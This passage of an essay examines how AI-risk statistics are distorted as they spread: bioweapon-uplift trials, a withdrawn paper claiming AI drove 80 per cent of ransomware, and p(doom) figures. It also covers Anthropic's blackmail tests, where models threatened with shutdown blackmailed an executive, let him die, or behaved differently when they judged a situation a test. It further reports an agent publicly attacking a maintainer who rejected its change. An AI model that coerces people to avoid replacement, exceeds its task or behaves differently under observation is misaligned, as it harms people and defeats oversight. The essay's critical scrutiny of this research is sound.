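Hong and colleagues had announced in advance that their main measure would be how many people completed three core tasks. Only five people did so with the internet alone and four with chatbots.

| Completed the core tasks | Internet only | Internet and chatbots |
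|---|---|---|
| Assumed when planning the trial | 18.8% | 40.4% |
| Forecast by experts and skilled forecasters | 12.0% | 27.0% |
| Observed | 6.6% | 5.2% |

The forecasters had expected chatbots to more than double the success rate. The result gives no sign of that, but doesn't rule it out. There were so few successes that two more in the chatbot group would have put it ahead. Hong and colleagues calculated that, even if chatbots had doubled the odds of success, their trial had only a 36 per cent chance of detecting the effect.

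People with chatbots did better on four of the five individual tasks, and on one of them 68.8 per cent succeeded, compared with 55.3 per cent of those without. None of the differences was statistically significant when Hong and colleagues counted all 153 people. They then pooled the tasks in a statistical model, a step they decided on after seeing how few people had finished. They estimated that chatbots raised success on a typical task about 1.4-fold, with a 95 per cent interval of 0.74 to 2.62. So the chatbots might have cut success by about a quarter or multiplied it by more than two and a half, though they put the chance that chatbots helped at about 85 per cent.

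Multiplying the 1.4 by itself for each task in a sequence would be a mistake, because the model gave a gain of only 1.3-fold for the three core tasks together, again with a wide interval. The intervals are also easy to confuse, because the one for the simple comparison of five successes with four (0.24 to 2.62) has the same upper limit as the one for a typical task, apparently by coincidence.

The participants' opinions are a good argument for comparison groups. Over the weeks, people without chatbots became more convinced that one would have helped them, while people with chatbots became less convinced that theirs had. Both groups rated YouTube as the most helpful resource. After an hour in a classroom with nothing to compare the chatbot with, students and teachers could easily have overrated it.

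In the same month, *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) reported much larger gains on work done entirely on a computer. Novices with chatbots often matched or outperformed experts, and the chatbots' safeguards did little to stop them. The two results are compatible, because the laboratory trial also required practical skill. Someone who reads only one of the studies could conclude that the danger has arrived or that there is none, depending on which one they read.

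### How the null result could become a zombie

A sceptic could turn the 5.2 and 6.6 per cent into "a trial showed that AI doesn't help people make biological weapons". That claim leaves out that the participants were novices, that they had eight weeks, that the researchers supplied the laboratory and materials, and that the trial could have missed a doubling. The paper's abstract makes this misreading easier, because Hong and colleagues write there that chatbots "did not substantially increase" completion, which is firmer than the numbers allow. Later they warn readers not to use the result as an estimate of the worst that the most advanced models could do.

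People could also leave out the date when they quote the trial. It ended in August 2025, and most of its chatbots were available when it began in June. AI companies have released more capable models since then, so a quotation from late 2026 that omits "mid-2025" describes systems that many people have stopped using. The RAND exercise is older still. Nobody appears to have published a comparable laboratory trial with newer models, so this one is still the best evidence available, and its result is not yet a zombie statistic. It would become one if a later trial found a clear uplift and people kept quoting the old result.

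Alarming claims can also go beyond their evidence, as a second RAND publication shows. Brent and McKelvey (2025), in *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*, held conversations with three models from 2024 and judged their guidance accurate. They argue that safety tests put too much weight on tacit knowledge, the practical skill that people find hard to put into words. Their title asserts an increase in risk, but the evidence they summarise covers what the models could explain and doesn't compare people who had the models with people who didn't. The trial's novices had newer chatbots and still mostly failed, which counts against the idea that good instructions are enough. That doesn't settle the matter, because Brent and McKelvey were writing about motivated users, who might be more persistent or more skilled. RAND publications can therefore be cited for either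 conclusion.

### Evidence that outsiders cannot see

In a 2023 blog post, Anthropic described more than 150 hours of work in which biosecurity experts tried to get dangerous information out of its models. It concluded that models without safeguards could speed up a malicious person's work compared with the internet alone. It called the effect "likely small today" but thought the risk could become real in two to three years. 1a3orn asked what "small" meant and whether the experts had spent a similar amount of time searching the internet, but nobody outside the company could tell. Seger and colleagues quoted the company's qualifications in one passage. In another, according to 1a3orn, they wrote that testing of Anthropic's Claude 2 had "identified significant potential for biosecurity risk", which sounds like a finding about a model already in use.

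The forecast of two to three years from 2023 pointed to 2025 or 2026, and the laboratory trial took place at the start of that period. The trial included Anthropic's own models, without filters, and the gain it found for novices was probably modest. The forecast might still be right about later models or more skilled people, but without the original data nobody can work out what result would have counted against it.

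The problem goes beyond one blog post because Anthropic built the same comparison into its safety rules. The 2023 rules, as quoted by Seger and colleagues, placed a model in a higher risk category if access to it would "substantially increase the risk of catastrophic misuse" compared with a world without chatbots. When a developer publishes such a judgement about uplift in a system card, the safety report that accompanies a new model, readers can check it only if the developer also publishes the comparison. Hong and colleagues cite a 2025 Anthropic document among the few earlier tests of practical laboratory work, and describe such tests as mostly small or short.

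Another SecureBio employee, replying to 1a3orn, explained that biosecurity researchers often hold back evidence because publishing it could help an attacker. 1a3orn answered that organisations asking for laws based on secret evidence should be especially open about everything else, and should pay critics to examine it with them. The employee pointed out that governments already base laws about nuclear secrets on classified information, but conceded that when a researcher misreads a secret example, fewer people can point out the mistake.

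Researchers can keep dangerous details secret and still publish the number of people tested, what the comparison group had and how each group scored. Hong and colleagues published all of this after an advisory board had weighed the risks. Mouton and colleagues published their teams' scores without the plans, but did not name the two chatbots they used, so nobody outside RAND can repeat the exercise with the same ones.

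## The 80 per cent ransomware figure and the 96 per cent blackmail rate

Siegel, Zeijlemaker and colleagues (2025) wrote in *Rethinking the Cybersecurity Arms Race* that AI drove 80 per cent of ransomware attacks in 2023 and 2024. Ransomware is software that locks a victim's files until the victim pays. Unlike Anthropic's early evidence on biological weapons, the paper was publicly available. Two of the four researchers worked at MIT Sloan, the business school of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, and two at Safe Security, which sells security products. They completed the paper in April 2025, and MIT Sloan withdrew it later that year.

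A second figure from 2025, that AI models resorted to blackmail 96 per cent of the time, came from a real experiment, but many people repeated it without mentioning the conditions of the experiment.

### How the ransomware paper counted

Siegel and colleagues labelled eight criminal groups as users of AI and counted every attack by those groups as an AI attack, which came to 2,272 of 2,811 recorded attacks, or 80.83 per cent. They do not describe checking individual attacks for signs of AI. LockBit, the most active group, accounted for 815 of these attacks, and all of them could have been counted if one member had once used a chatbot to correct an email.

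The total of 2,811 is also doubtful. Siegel and colleagues present it as all recorded ransomware attacks, but it equals the sum of the 2024 figures in a later table of ten "AI associated" groups. These are the original eight plus Play and Medusa, which account for the other 539 attacks. The researchers seem to have divided the attacks of eight groups by the attacks of ten, leaving out every other group. Since they label all ten groups AI-associated, the same method should have given 100 per cent.

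They also report a "dramatic surge" in ransomware. In their own table, the eight groups had 2,262 attacks in 2023 and 2,272 in 2024.

The figure depends on evidence that these groups used AI, which is cited in a footnote for each group. For four groups, responsible for three-quarters of the 2,272 attacks, the footnote cites an advisory from the US government's cybersecurity agency, CISA. Gooding (2025), in *Security Community Slams MIT-linked Report Claiming AI Powers 80% of Ransomware*, pointed out that none of the advisories mentions AI. For Akira, the third-largest group, the researchers cited a web page whose title says the group is "poised to unleash AI-driven attacks in 2025", which is a prediction and can't show what Akira did in 2024. Only one of the eight footnotes, to a report on Funksec by the security firm Check Point, has a title that describes a group as already "powered by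 AI". Funksec had 74 attacks, less than 3 per cent of all the attacks studied. For a longer table of 29 hacking groups, Siegel and colleagues cited a Microsoft post and a list on GitHub, a site for sharing code, without matching either to particular groups.

### How the figure spread

The claim had already become stronger within the paper. In the body, Siegel and colleagues attributed the attacks to groups "utilizing AI", but in the summary they wrote that AI "drives" them. Safe Security's *Emerging Threats in Cybersecurity* went further and said AI was "automating over 80% of ransomware operations". It also credited the working paper with documenting a 60 per cent surge in AI-driven phishing and deepfake fraud. The working paper, which was the firm's own, mentions such an increase but gives no source for it.

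In September 2025 MIT Sloan published an article headed "80 percent of ransomware attacks now use artificial intelligence", according to a news report reproduced in Briefly's *MIT Sloan shelves paper about AI-driven ransomware*. A copy of the article on the website Notas Pampeanas announces a list of the top ten "AI-generated ransomware threat actors", which wrongly implies that AI created the gangs.

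Other sites soon repeated the figure. Sivesind (2025), in *When Ransomware Meets AI*, wrote that the statistic "isn't theoretical" and came from comprehensive data. Red Sky Alliance's *AI & Ransomware Together* contains nearly the same sentences. Çelebi (2025), in *MIT Sloan*, reported a sharp increase in attacks using AI, which the paper's counts don't show. TechRadar inverted the 80 per cent figure in its headline, *Only 20% of ransomware is not powered by AI*.

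Rosenquist (2025), in *Artificial intelligence used in 80% of ransomware attacks*, linked directly to the paper, which did contain the figure. A citation audit that only compared the article with its source would therefore have found nothing wrong. The fault was in the paper's own footnotes.

### The withdrawal

Kevin Beaumont, a security researcher who tracks ransomware groups, was the most prominent critic. In the report that Briefly reproduces, he complained that the paper claimed without evidence that almost every major group used AI, and said his own monitoring showed this was untrue. He also objected that it treated Emotet, malware he described as long dead, as AI-driven. (Siegel and colleagues had credited Emotet with "AI-like features", though in a list of the capabilities of AI-powered ransomware.) Marcus Hutchins, another researcher, mocked the methods, according to TechRadar's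 *Well, that is awkward*. MIT Sloan removed the paper and gave its September article a more neutral title, according to Techzine's *Report on AI-driven ransomware gave misleading picture*.

Beaumont's conclusion also goes further than his evidence. Pixel Envy's *MIT Sloan Quietly Shelves A.I. Ransomware Study* quotes him as saying that "Generative AI ransomware is not a thing". His reason is that firms that investigate break-ins still blame stolen passwords and unpatched equipment. That is good evidence of how criminals get in, but it doesn't show whether they used AI for other work, such as writing code or ransom notes. Check Point had described at least one group as powered by AI. The real share of attacks involving AI is unknown.

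The articles stayed online after the paper was withdrawn. A copy of Sivesind's article saved in July 2026 still contains the 80.83 per cent figure. An old article left online isn't a new repetition, so this alone doesn't make the figure a zombie statistic. But a writer who searches for a number on AI and ransomware can still find it there.

### What one run of the blackmail test was

In June 2025 Anthropic's *Agentic misalignment* reported tests of 16 models from several developers. In each run, a model wrote a single text in response to a prompt. The prompt cast the model as "Alex", an agent overseeing email at a fictional company, and included company messages showing that an executive called Kyle Johnson was having an affair and planned to shut Alex down that day. The model wrote out its reasoning and then any emails for Alex to send. Another model, Claude Sonnet 3.7, judged whether the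 result counted as blackmail, with some help from a search for set phrases.

Researchers ran this prompt 100 times with each model. For Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, 96 of the 100 responses from each model counted as blackmail. Anthropic also showed Claude operating a simulated desktop in the same story, but the rate does not come from that demonstration. With 100 runs, the 95 per cent interval for the rate is roughly 90 to 98 per cent. The interval covers only repetitions of this one prompt, not how the models would behave in a different story.

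Anthropic designed the story to get this result, repeatedly rewriting the prompts to make two of its own models, Opus 4 and Sonnet 3.6, more likely to misbehave. Its researchers also closed off the alternatives to blackmail by writing that colleagues had already failed to change Kyle's mind, that the chief executive and the board were out of reach, and that Kyle's possible successors agreed with him. Anthropic concedes that putting the affair and the shutdown plan so close together may have made blackmail unusually obvious.

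In the version with the 96 per cent rate, the model also had an assigned goal of serving American interests, which the company was abandoning. In another version, the model had no assigned goal, and the emails described its replacement as having the same priorities.

| Model | Threat of replacement and conflicting goal | Threat of replacement only |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | 96% | 86% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 96% | 73% |
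| GPT-4.1 | 80% | about 0 |
| Grok 3 Beta | 80% | 51% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 79% | 66% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 65% | 1% |
| GPT-4o | 15% | about 0 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | about 0 | about 0 |
| Median of all 16 models | 79% | about 32% |

In a control version with neither a threat nor a conflict, no model produced blackmail. Telling Opus 4 not to use personal affairs as leverage, along with two similar instructions, cut its blackmail rate from 96 to 37 per cent.

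### Eighty-four and ninety-six

People often confuse the 96 per cent with the 84 per cent that Anthropic published several weeks earlier in the system card for Claude Opus 4. The card, as Willison quotes it, describes a similar story in which an engineer having an affair is about to replace the model. The prompt told the model to consider the long-term consequences of its actions for its goals. Claude Opus 4 attempted blackmail in 84 per cent of runs, even when the emails said that the replacement shared its values. The closest match in the June tests is therefore the 86 per cent in the table. The 84 and 96 per cent figures come from different prompts, so the increase doesn't mean that the model got worse.

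*When AI Turns to Coercion*, a blog post, merges the 84 and 96 per cent figures into a single rate of "84 %–96 %". It also gives the range across models as 65 to 96 per cent, which leaves out the five models with the lowest rates. But the post understates the danger when it puts "sabotage / lethal actions" at up to 12 per cent. In Anthropic's most extreme test, which gave models the chance to let an executive die by cancelling an emergency alert, the highest rate was 94 per cent.

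Fortune (2025) and Dataconomy's *Anthropic finds AI models chose blackmail to survive* (2025) both reported on 23 June that DeepSeek-R1 had the lowest rate, at 79 per cent. Both name the same five models that Anthropic lists in one sentence of its article. In the next sentence, Anthropic says that Llama 4 Maverick did not blackmail at all with the same prompt.

Smith, in *Anthropic Study*, a page labelled as AI-generated, announced that "96% of AI Models Chose Blackmail". This turns a share of runs into a share of models, and no whole number out of 16 models makes 96 per cent. (Fifteen of the 16 did produce blackmail at least once, which is 94 per cent.)

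Headlines also left out the test setting. PC Gamer's *Anthropic says its Claude AI will resort to blackmail* gave the 84 per cent figure in its headline without mentioning a test. Zeff's (2025) *Anthropic says most AI models, not just Claude, will resort to blackmail* also omitted the test from its headline, though the article reported Anthropic's view that blackmail is unlikely and uncommon. Anthropic had written that it knew of no such behaviour in real deployments, and that its research "in no way suggested that models have a penchant for blackmailing people spontaneously".

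### The comparison with ape language

A month after the tests, researchers at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, criticised this kind of work in *Lessons from a Chimp* (Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues, 2025). They compared research on "scheming", in which an AI system covertly pursues goals its makers don't want, with attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach sign language to apes. A chimpanzee called Washoe famously signed "water bird" on seeing a swan, and ape researchers collected such moments without asking how often they would happen by chance. The ape research collapsed after the psychologist Herb Terrace found from recordings of his own chimpanzee, Nim, that the trainers had been unconsciously prompting the signs.

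Summerfield and colleagues see four similar faults in research on scheming: reliance on anecdotes, missing control conditions, vague theory, and language that attributes intentions to models without good grounds. They argue that the blackmail study proves models can blackmail but says little about how inclined they are to do so, or how common it would be in the real world. Nobody knows whether the blackmail would have occurred in a less contrived story.

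Some of these criticisms fit the blackmail study better than others, and Summerfield and colleagues say that not all of them apply to every paper. Anthropic had a control condition and ran each prompt 100 times instead of picking out a striking transcript. It also explained in its main article how it had closed off the alternatives to blackmail, whereas Summerfield and colleagues mention only the supplementary material.

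Their question about whether a model is scheming or just following instructions is harder to settle, and the results differ between models. GPT-4.1's blackmail rate fell from 80 per cent to about zero once it no longer had a goal that clashed with the company's, which fits the idea that it was following its instructions too zealously. Opus 4 still blackmailed in 86 per cent of runs without an assigned goal, which instruction-following explains less well. But it could have been continuing a story in which blackmail was the obvious next step. Summerfield and colleagues compare models to actors, whose behaviour on stage is a poor guide to what they do at home.

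### From a test rate to a real-world rate

How often models commit blackmail in real use depends on how often they meet a situation that could prompt it and on what they then do. Anthropic estimated only the second, for one situation. Suppose, for illustration, that one deployment in a million gave a model access to email, a threat of replacement and a damaging secret. A 96 per cent rate would then mean about one case of blackmail per million deployments. A hundred million deployments would produce about 96 cases, and the best argument for doing the tests is that developers would want to know about the behaviour before then.

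Anthropic also told Opus 4 to consider whether it was in a test before acting. In 500 runs, it wrote that the situation was real 21.4 per cent of the time and that it was a test 64.8 per cent of the time, and otherwise did not say. It blackmailed in 55.1 per cent of the runs it called real and 6.5 per cent of those it called tests. Anthropic suggests that tests may therefore underestimate misbehaviour in realistic settings. That is possible, but the company admits that a model's written reasoning may not reflect what produces its behaviour. Across all 500 runs, the blackmail rate must have been between 16 and 30 per cent, depending on what the model did in the runs where it did not say, so a short instruction in the prompt was enough to bring the rate far below 96 per cent.

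### Results since 2025

Anthropic has since changed its training. According to Anthropic's *Teaching Claude why*, Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored close to zero on the blackmail test after training on invented dilemmas, but it still misbehaved in situations far from those in its training. Researchers later got the same improvement from a much smaller set of examples that looked less like the test. In these, the model advised a user facing an ethical dilemma. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues published the technical account, also titled *Teaching Claude Why*, in May 2026.

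That month The Next Web (2026) reported that every Claude model since October 2025 had scored zero on the evaluation, and that Anthropic said it had eliminated the behaviour from the models it releases. Like the 96 per cent, the zero measures only how models respond to particular invented situations, and Anthropic now trains its models to handle that kind of situation.

In *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026) found other failures in newer models, which secretly altered code and helped to conceal fraud in simulations. They stress that these were not real incidents, and they advise caution about the rates because they searched deliberately for failures. A low rate for one model may only mean that they did not find the setup most likely to make it fail.

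One reported case comes from outside the laboratory. An AI agent running on OpenClaw, software that gives agents broad permissions, proposed a change to matplotlib, a code library. After a human maintainer rejected the change, the agent published a personal attack on him to pressure him to accept it. This is coercion, though the agent carried out its attack instead of threatening one. One incident is not enough to estimate a rate, because nobody has counted how many agents met a similar refusal and did nothing. Anthropic's statement that it knew of no real cases dates from June 2025, and anyone who repeats it should now include that date.

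### What a careful citation would include

An accurate sentence about the ransomware paper might be: "In a 2025 working paper, since withdrawn, researchers attributed 2,272 ransomware attacks to eight groups that they believed used AI." It can't include the 80 per cent figure, because the total behind it apparently covers only ten groups. It also doesn't imply that AI played a part in any particular attack.

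A sentence about the blackmail tests can include the percentage, as in "In June 2025, Claude Opus 4 attempted blackmail in 96 of 100 runs of a fictional scenario that Anthropic had designed to leave it few other ways to avoid replacement." A sentence about AI models in general also needs the range across the 16 models tested, from about zero to 96 per cent. A sentence about Claude models in late 2026 needs a newer result.

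## Which mechanisms the AI figures share with the older cases

The 80 per cent ransomware figure was wrong from the start. The 96 per cent blackmail rate was a sound count, but people claimed more from it than it showed. The older cases include both kinds of error.

The table below compares ten cases. "Wording" means that someone changed what the figure claimed, and "conditions" means that someone left out a limit on who or what it covered. "Trusted source" means that people relied on a respected name that had not produced the figure or had not checked it. Citation bias, amplification, transmutation and dead ends have Greenberg's meanings. D marks a mechanism that someone has documented at least once, P marks one that the circumstances make plausible, and a dash marks one that nobody has measured.

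| Case | Wording | Conditions | Citation bias | Amplification | Transmutation | Dead ends | Trusted source | Out of date |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Child gun deaths | D | – | – | P | – | – | P | – |
| Family violence | D | D | – | D | D | D | D | D |
| β amyloid | D | P | D | D | D | D | P | P |
| 1980 opioid letter | D | D | – | P | D | – | P | – |
| Irrigation | D | P | – | D | D | D | D | D |
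| Surveys of AI researchers | D | D | P | P | D | – | – | P |
| Energy per chatbot query | D | D | – | D | D | – | D | D |
| Chatbots and biological weapons | P | P | P | D | – | – | P | P |
| AI-driven ransomware | D | – | – | D | D | D | P | P |
| AI blackmail tests | D | D | – | P | P | – | – | P |

Changed wording is the mechanism that the old and new cases most clearly share. A ratio of costs became a ratio of energy, and a share of test runs became a share of AI models, much as a claim that gun deaths had doubled once became a claim that they had doubled 45 times. The trusted-source effect also looks similar. The irrigation figures carried the name of the FAO's Aquastat, and the energy estimate carried the International Energy Agency's.

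A D requires only one documented example, so the table doesn't show how common each mechanism is. The research behind the rows is also very uneven. Greenberg, Leung and colleagues, and Puy and colleagues searched whole literatures, while the best audit of an AI figure covered 100 news articles. A dash in an AI row may only mean that nobody has looked.

### The missing citation network

Only the β amyloid row has a D for citation bias, because only Greenberg counted the citations to supportive and critical data. The surveys of researchers and forecasters on AI extinction gave very different medians for related questions. Someone could do a similar count for these surveys to test whether the high estimates get more citations than the low ones, allowing for each survey's size and date.

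Nobody appears to have published that count, or a citation network of Greenberg's kind for any probability of AI catastrophe. The nearest work from the past two years is a review by Jascha Bareis and colleagues of 81 peer-reviewed papers on existential risk from AI. Human-IST's *AI going rogue?* (2026), a notice from a research institute at the University of Fribourg, reports that they found bold, often unsubstantiated claims, including speculative calculations of tipping points. Bareis and colleagues assessed the papers' arguments but did not trace any claim from reference to reference, so their review can't show whether citation made any claim look better supported than it was.

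### How sensible people can copy a wrong answer

Greenberg suggested that belief in the β amyloid claim might have been an information cascade. Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch (1992) built a simple model of how such cascades happen in *A Theory of Fads, Fashion, Custom, and Cultural Change as Informational Cascades*. People in the model choose whether to adopt a behaviour, but it works equally well for accepting a claim.

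People decide one at a time whether the claim is true. It is as likely to be true as false, and each person receives a private signal that is right with probability p. Everyone can see earlier decisions but not earlier signals. Each person wants the right answer and tosses a coin if the evidence is evenly balanced.

Suppose the claim is true and p is 0.7. The first person has only a hint to go on, and so accepts the claim 70 per cent of the time. The second person can work out the first person's hint from the decision. If the two hints agree, the second person follows them, and if they conflict, the second person tosses the coin. After two decisions there are three possibilities:

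Both accept the claim: 0.7 × (0.7 + 0.3 × ½) = 0.595

Both reject it: 0.3 × (0.3 + 0.7 × ½) = 0.195

They disagree: 1 − 0.595 − 0.195 = 0.21

If the first two people both accepted the claim, the third accepts too, even with an unfavourable hint. The first person's acceptance reveals a favourable hint, which cancels the third person's unfavourable one. The second person's acceptance is still evidence for the claim, because once the first person has accepted, the second would accept 85 per cent of the time if the claim were true and 65 per cent if it were false. The third person would therefore accept with either hint, so the fourth learns nothing from that decision and reasons in the same way. Everyone afterwards also accepts, and only the first two decisions contain any information about the claim, however many people agree.

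If the first two disagreed, their decisions cancel out and the third person starts afresh. The chance that a cascade ends up wrong is therefore the chance of a wrong pair divided by the chance of any matching pair:

0.195 ÷ (0.595 + 0.195) = 0.247

About a quarter of cascades settle on the wrong answer, although nobody has lied or reasoned badly. A crowd in a cascade is therefore hardly more reliable than one person with one hint, who is right 70 per cent of the time. Eleven people who showed each other their hints and went with the majority would be right about 92 per cent of the time. Cascades also start quickly, and with hints of this quality the chance that ten people decide without starting one is about 0.04 per cent (0.21⁵). Cascades go wrong 37 per cent of the time when each hint has a 60 per cent chance of being right, but only 6 per cent of the time when that chance is 90 per cent.

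As in the model, a reader sees that an author accepted a figure but usually not what the author checked. Many people who copy a figure have even less to go on than the people in the model, because they have no information of their own about land, muscle fibres or chatbots.

Unlike cascades, zombie statistics are hard to reverse by publishing a correction. Bikhchandani and colleagues argue that cascades are fragile because they rest on so little information that a small amount of public news can reverse them. The land claim survived its correction, though the correction may never have reached the person at Oxfam Ireland who tweeted the claim. Some people also want a particular number, as Reuter said of the drug estimates, while everybody in the cascade model only wants to be right. The model can therefore explain more easily how a weak figure becomes accepted than why it survives being refuted.

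### Ten sources that count as two

Even when people do not copy each other outright, they may make the same mistakes. Suppose n people estimate the same quantity, their errors are equally large on average, and any two people's errors have a correlation of ρ. A correlation of 0 means that one person's error does not help predict another's, and a correlation of 1 means that everyone is wrong by the same amount in the same direction.

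Statisticians measure the typical size of errors by their variance. If one estimate has variance V, the average of m independent estimates has variance V ÷ m. The average of n correlated estimates has a larger variance:

(V ÷ n) × (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

Setting the two equal gives the number of independent estimates that the n correlated ones are worth:

m = n ÷ (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

Ten estimates with a correlation of 0.5 are equivalent to 10 ÷ 5.5, or about 1.8, independent ones. A hundred are equivalent to 1.98, and no number of them can be equivalent to more than two. At a correlation of 0.2, ten estimates are equivalent to 3.6 independent ones. At a correlation of 1, they are equivalent to one, as when ten newspapers print the same figure of 2.9 watt-hours.

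Agreement alone does not prove correlation, because independent people who are all nearly right will also agree. A shared origin is the reason to suspect correlation. All four papers that supported the β amyloid claim came from one laboratory, and the irrigation models used the same map.

In June 2025 Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2025) argued that one or two worried employees would be easy to dismiss, but that at least ten people had left the biggest AI companies over grave concerns about the technology. If the ten people's errors had a correlation of 0.5, their judgements about the danger would carry about as much weight as one or two independent judgements. Nobody has measured the correlation, so the 0.5 is only an illustration, but people who worked at a few companies and heard the same arguments are unlikely to be independent. The resignations do show that sincere worry extended beyond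 one or two employees, because those who left gave up well-paid jobs.

The same discount applies to people who think the danger is negligible, because ten sceptics who share an argument about the limits of current AI systems do not provide ten independent reasons to dismiss the danger.

### What Hinton, Musk and Amodei said

Journalists often list the probabilities that well-known people give for an AI disaster, known in the field as p(doom). The lists multiplied in September 2026, after Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and accused the leading AI companies of gambling with people's lives. Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's alignment science team, publicly supported him and gave his own figure. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* listed it with figures from Elon Musk, Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei, and Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel prizewinner and AI pioneer.

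| Person | Probability | Outcome in the person's statement | Period |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hinton, 2025 interview | 10–20% | AI systems "take over" | None in the quoted answer |
| Musk, various remarks | Up to 20% | AI "will end humanity" | None in the quoted remarks |
| Amodei, September 2025 | 25% | Things go "really, really badly" | None in the quoted answer |
| Hubinger, September 2026 | Over 10% | Human extinction | The next ten years |

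Only Hubinger specified both an outcome and a time period. These four people were not all estimating the same quantity, so the formula for correlated estimates does not apply to their figures.

Hinton's figure has changed most in the retelling. In the 2025 interview, quoted in Fortune's *‘Godfather of AI’ says AI is like a cute tiger cub*, he put the chance that AI systems would take control away from people at 10 to 20 per cent, and called it a "wild guess". Axios's 2026 list gives the same percentages as the chance of human extinction. TechRadar's *Top AI researcher says AI will end humanity*, a list from 2024, attributes to him a 10 per cent chance that AI will wipe people out within 20 years. Digital Watch's *Are we creating alien beings?*, a summary of one of his talks, reports a 20 per cent chance of "catastrophic outcomes" within 20 years. Hinton may have said different things on different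 occasions, but merging the versions produces a forecast he may never have made.

Hinton's early answer was vaguer still. *Geoffrey Hinton—Full "not inconceivable" quote* reproduces a 2023 interview in which the interviewer asked him to put a number on the danger. He laughed, said it was somewhere between 0 and 100 per cent, and would go no further than "not inconceivable".

In 2024 Hinton also said that he actually thought the risk was above 50 per cent, but gave 10 to 20 per cent to take account of what everybody he knew believed. Adjusting for other people's opinions is reasonable, but it makes his published figure partly an average of theirs. A list that also includes those people's own figures counts some opinions twice.

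Musk and Hinton have cited each other. According to TechRadar, Musk said in 2024 that he probably agreed with Hinton about the chance that AI would end humanity. In the 2025 interview, Hinton said he was in "the unfortunate position of happening to agree with Elon Musk" on 10 to 20 per cent. Neither remark proves that one man took the number from the other. But a reader who finds both names in a list will probably assume that they reached it separately, and may be counting one estimate twice.

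Amodei had given a range of 10 to 25 per cent before September 2025, when an Axios journalist asked for his p(doom) on stage. He said he hated the term, then gave a 25 per cent chance that things would go "really, really badly" and a 75 per cent chance that they would go "really, really well". These add up to 100, which leaves no room for outcomes in between and suggests that he was describing his general outlook more than making a forecast. Axios' *Amodei on AI* (2025) defines p(doom) as the probability that AI destroys humanity, though Amodei had not said that. Windows Central described his answer as a 25 per cent chance of AI "dooming us all", while the article's web address describes it as a warning about job losses.

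Axios's June 2025 column had already combined Musk's and Amodei's figures into a 1 in 10, "maybe 1 in 5", chance that AI "wipes away our species", and asked whether readers would board a plane at those odds. Plane crash rates come from counts of flights and crashes, and a crash is a definite event. Nobody has a comparable count for AI going "really, really badly", which is also a less clearly defined outcome.

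The figures at both ends of the lists are no more exact. TechRadar gives the estimate of Roman Yampolskiy, an AI safety researcher, as 99.999999 per cent, while Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* gives it as 99.99 per cent. Both look like certainty, but the chance of survival is 10,000 times greater under the Axios figure. Yann LeCun, an AI pioneer who thinks the danger is tiny, has compared it with an asteroid strike and, in Axios's list, with nuclear war. Neither comparison states a probability, though lists also give his estimate as less than 0.01 per cent.

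That Axios article warns readers that people use "doom" for extinction, for the collapse of civilisation or for a loss of human control. The choice of meaning can change an estimate considerably. In 2023 Paul Christiano, formerly head of alignment at OpenAI, put the chance that humanity irreversibly damages its future within ten years of building powerful AI at about 50 per cent, and the chance of an AI takeover at about 20 per cent. A list with one number for each person usually gives only the 50 per cent figure.

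A panel of experts gives an even clearer example. Between May and June 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how well people predict events, asked them how likely AI was to kill more than a tenth of the world's population within a five-year period. Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* reports the median expert's answers under two assumptions about how fast AI improves up to 2030:

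| Catastrophe by | Slow progress | Rapid progress |
|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 0.08% | 1% |
| 2050 | 1% | 5% |
| 2100 | 2% | 10% |

The same panel's estimates of the same outcome differ by a factor of 125 depending on the date and the speed of progress. Rapid progress means that AI can match or surpass the best humans at both mental and physical tasks. Journalists could truthfully write that experts put the chance of an AI catastrophe at 10 per cent or at 2 per cent. Readers would learn little from either figure without the condition attached to it, and neither is an estimate of the chance of extinction.

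### Where the AI figures differ

Greenberg traced the β amyloid claim to ten papers with experiments, which he could compare. A careful researcher tracing an elicited probability can establish what Hinton said on stage, when, and in answer to what question, but there is no dataset behind the figure. The probability may still rest on good reasoning, but a reader has to judge the arguments directly. Other AI figures, such as the energy of a query and the outcome of a blackmail test, are measurements that anyone with the records could check.

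The older audits could rely on publication databases, but the AI figures also spread through posts, talks and interviews, which are hard to trace. Coxon's post had more than 150 million views, according to The Next Web's *AI researchers back an extinction warning as the Pentagon rejects it*, and no citation index records who saw it or repeated a number from it. The opioid letter had this problem on a smaller scale, since nobody logged what sales representatives told doctors. But most AI sources are recent and online, so a patient reader can often trace in an afternoon what would have taken land economists months.

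The AI figures go out of date, and the energy estimates are the clearest example. Elicited probabilities do too, because people revise their beliefs as the technology changes. Axios observed in September 2026 that AI systems had changed dramatically in a year, but its list dated only Amodei's figure, not Hinton's or Musk's. A reader could easily take a remark from 2024 as a reaction to the models of 2026.

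Incentives influenced the older figures too, but usually in one obvious direction. Opioid companies wanted a low risk of addiction, and campaigners tended to want high counts of victims. For AI companies the direction is less clear. According to Axios, critics saw Hubinger's warning as fear marketing, because Anthropic was weeks from a share sale that could value it at $2 trillion, and a dangerous product may sound like a powerful one. Others called the warning a communications disaster for Anthropic, which is hard to reconcile with the marketing theory. Coxon said he had left two months before his shares would have vested and so gained nothing from a higher valuation. AI companies also benefit when people think their products are harmless or use little electricity. Motives like these are a reason to check a figure, but they can't show whether it is too high or too low.

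### Quoting one good survey

A figure is not suspect just because it is quoted often. Governments quote their census figures thousands of times without creating a woozle. Grace and colleagues ran one of the few large surveys that ask AI researchers about extinction, so writers who need such a figure use it. Citing the survey itself also avoids what Greenberg called amplification.

Frequent citation and a cascade can look identical from outside. Under Bikhchandani and colleagues' definition, a person is in a cascade when their decision no longer depends on their own information. A writer who would have printed the figure whatever the survey contained is in a cascade, even if they cite it correctly. A writer who read the survey question and would have left the figure out if the sample had been poor is not, and neither is someone who checked the figure once and has quoted it for years.

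Citing the source directly is not enough to pass this test, since many authors who cited Porter and Jick's letter had probably never read it.

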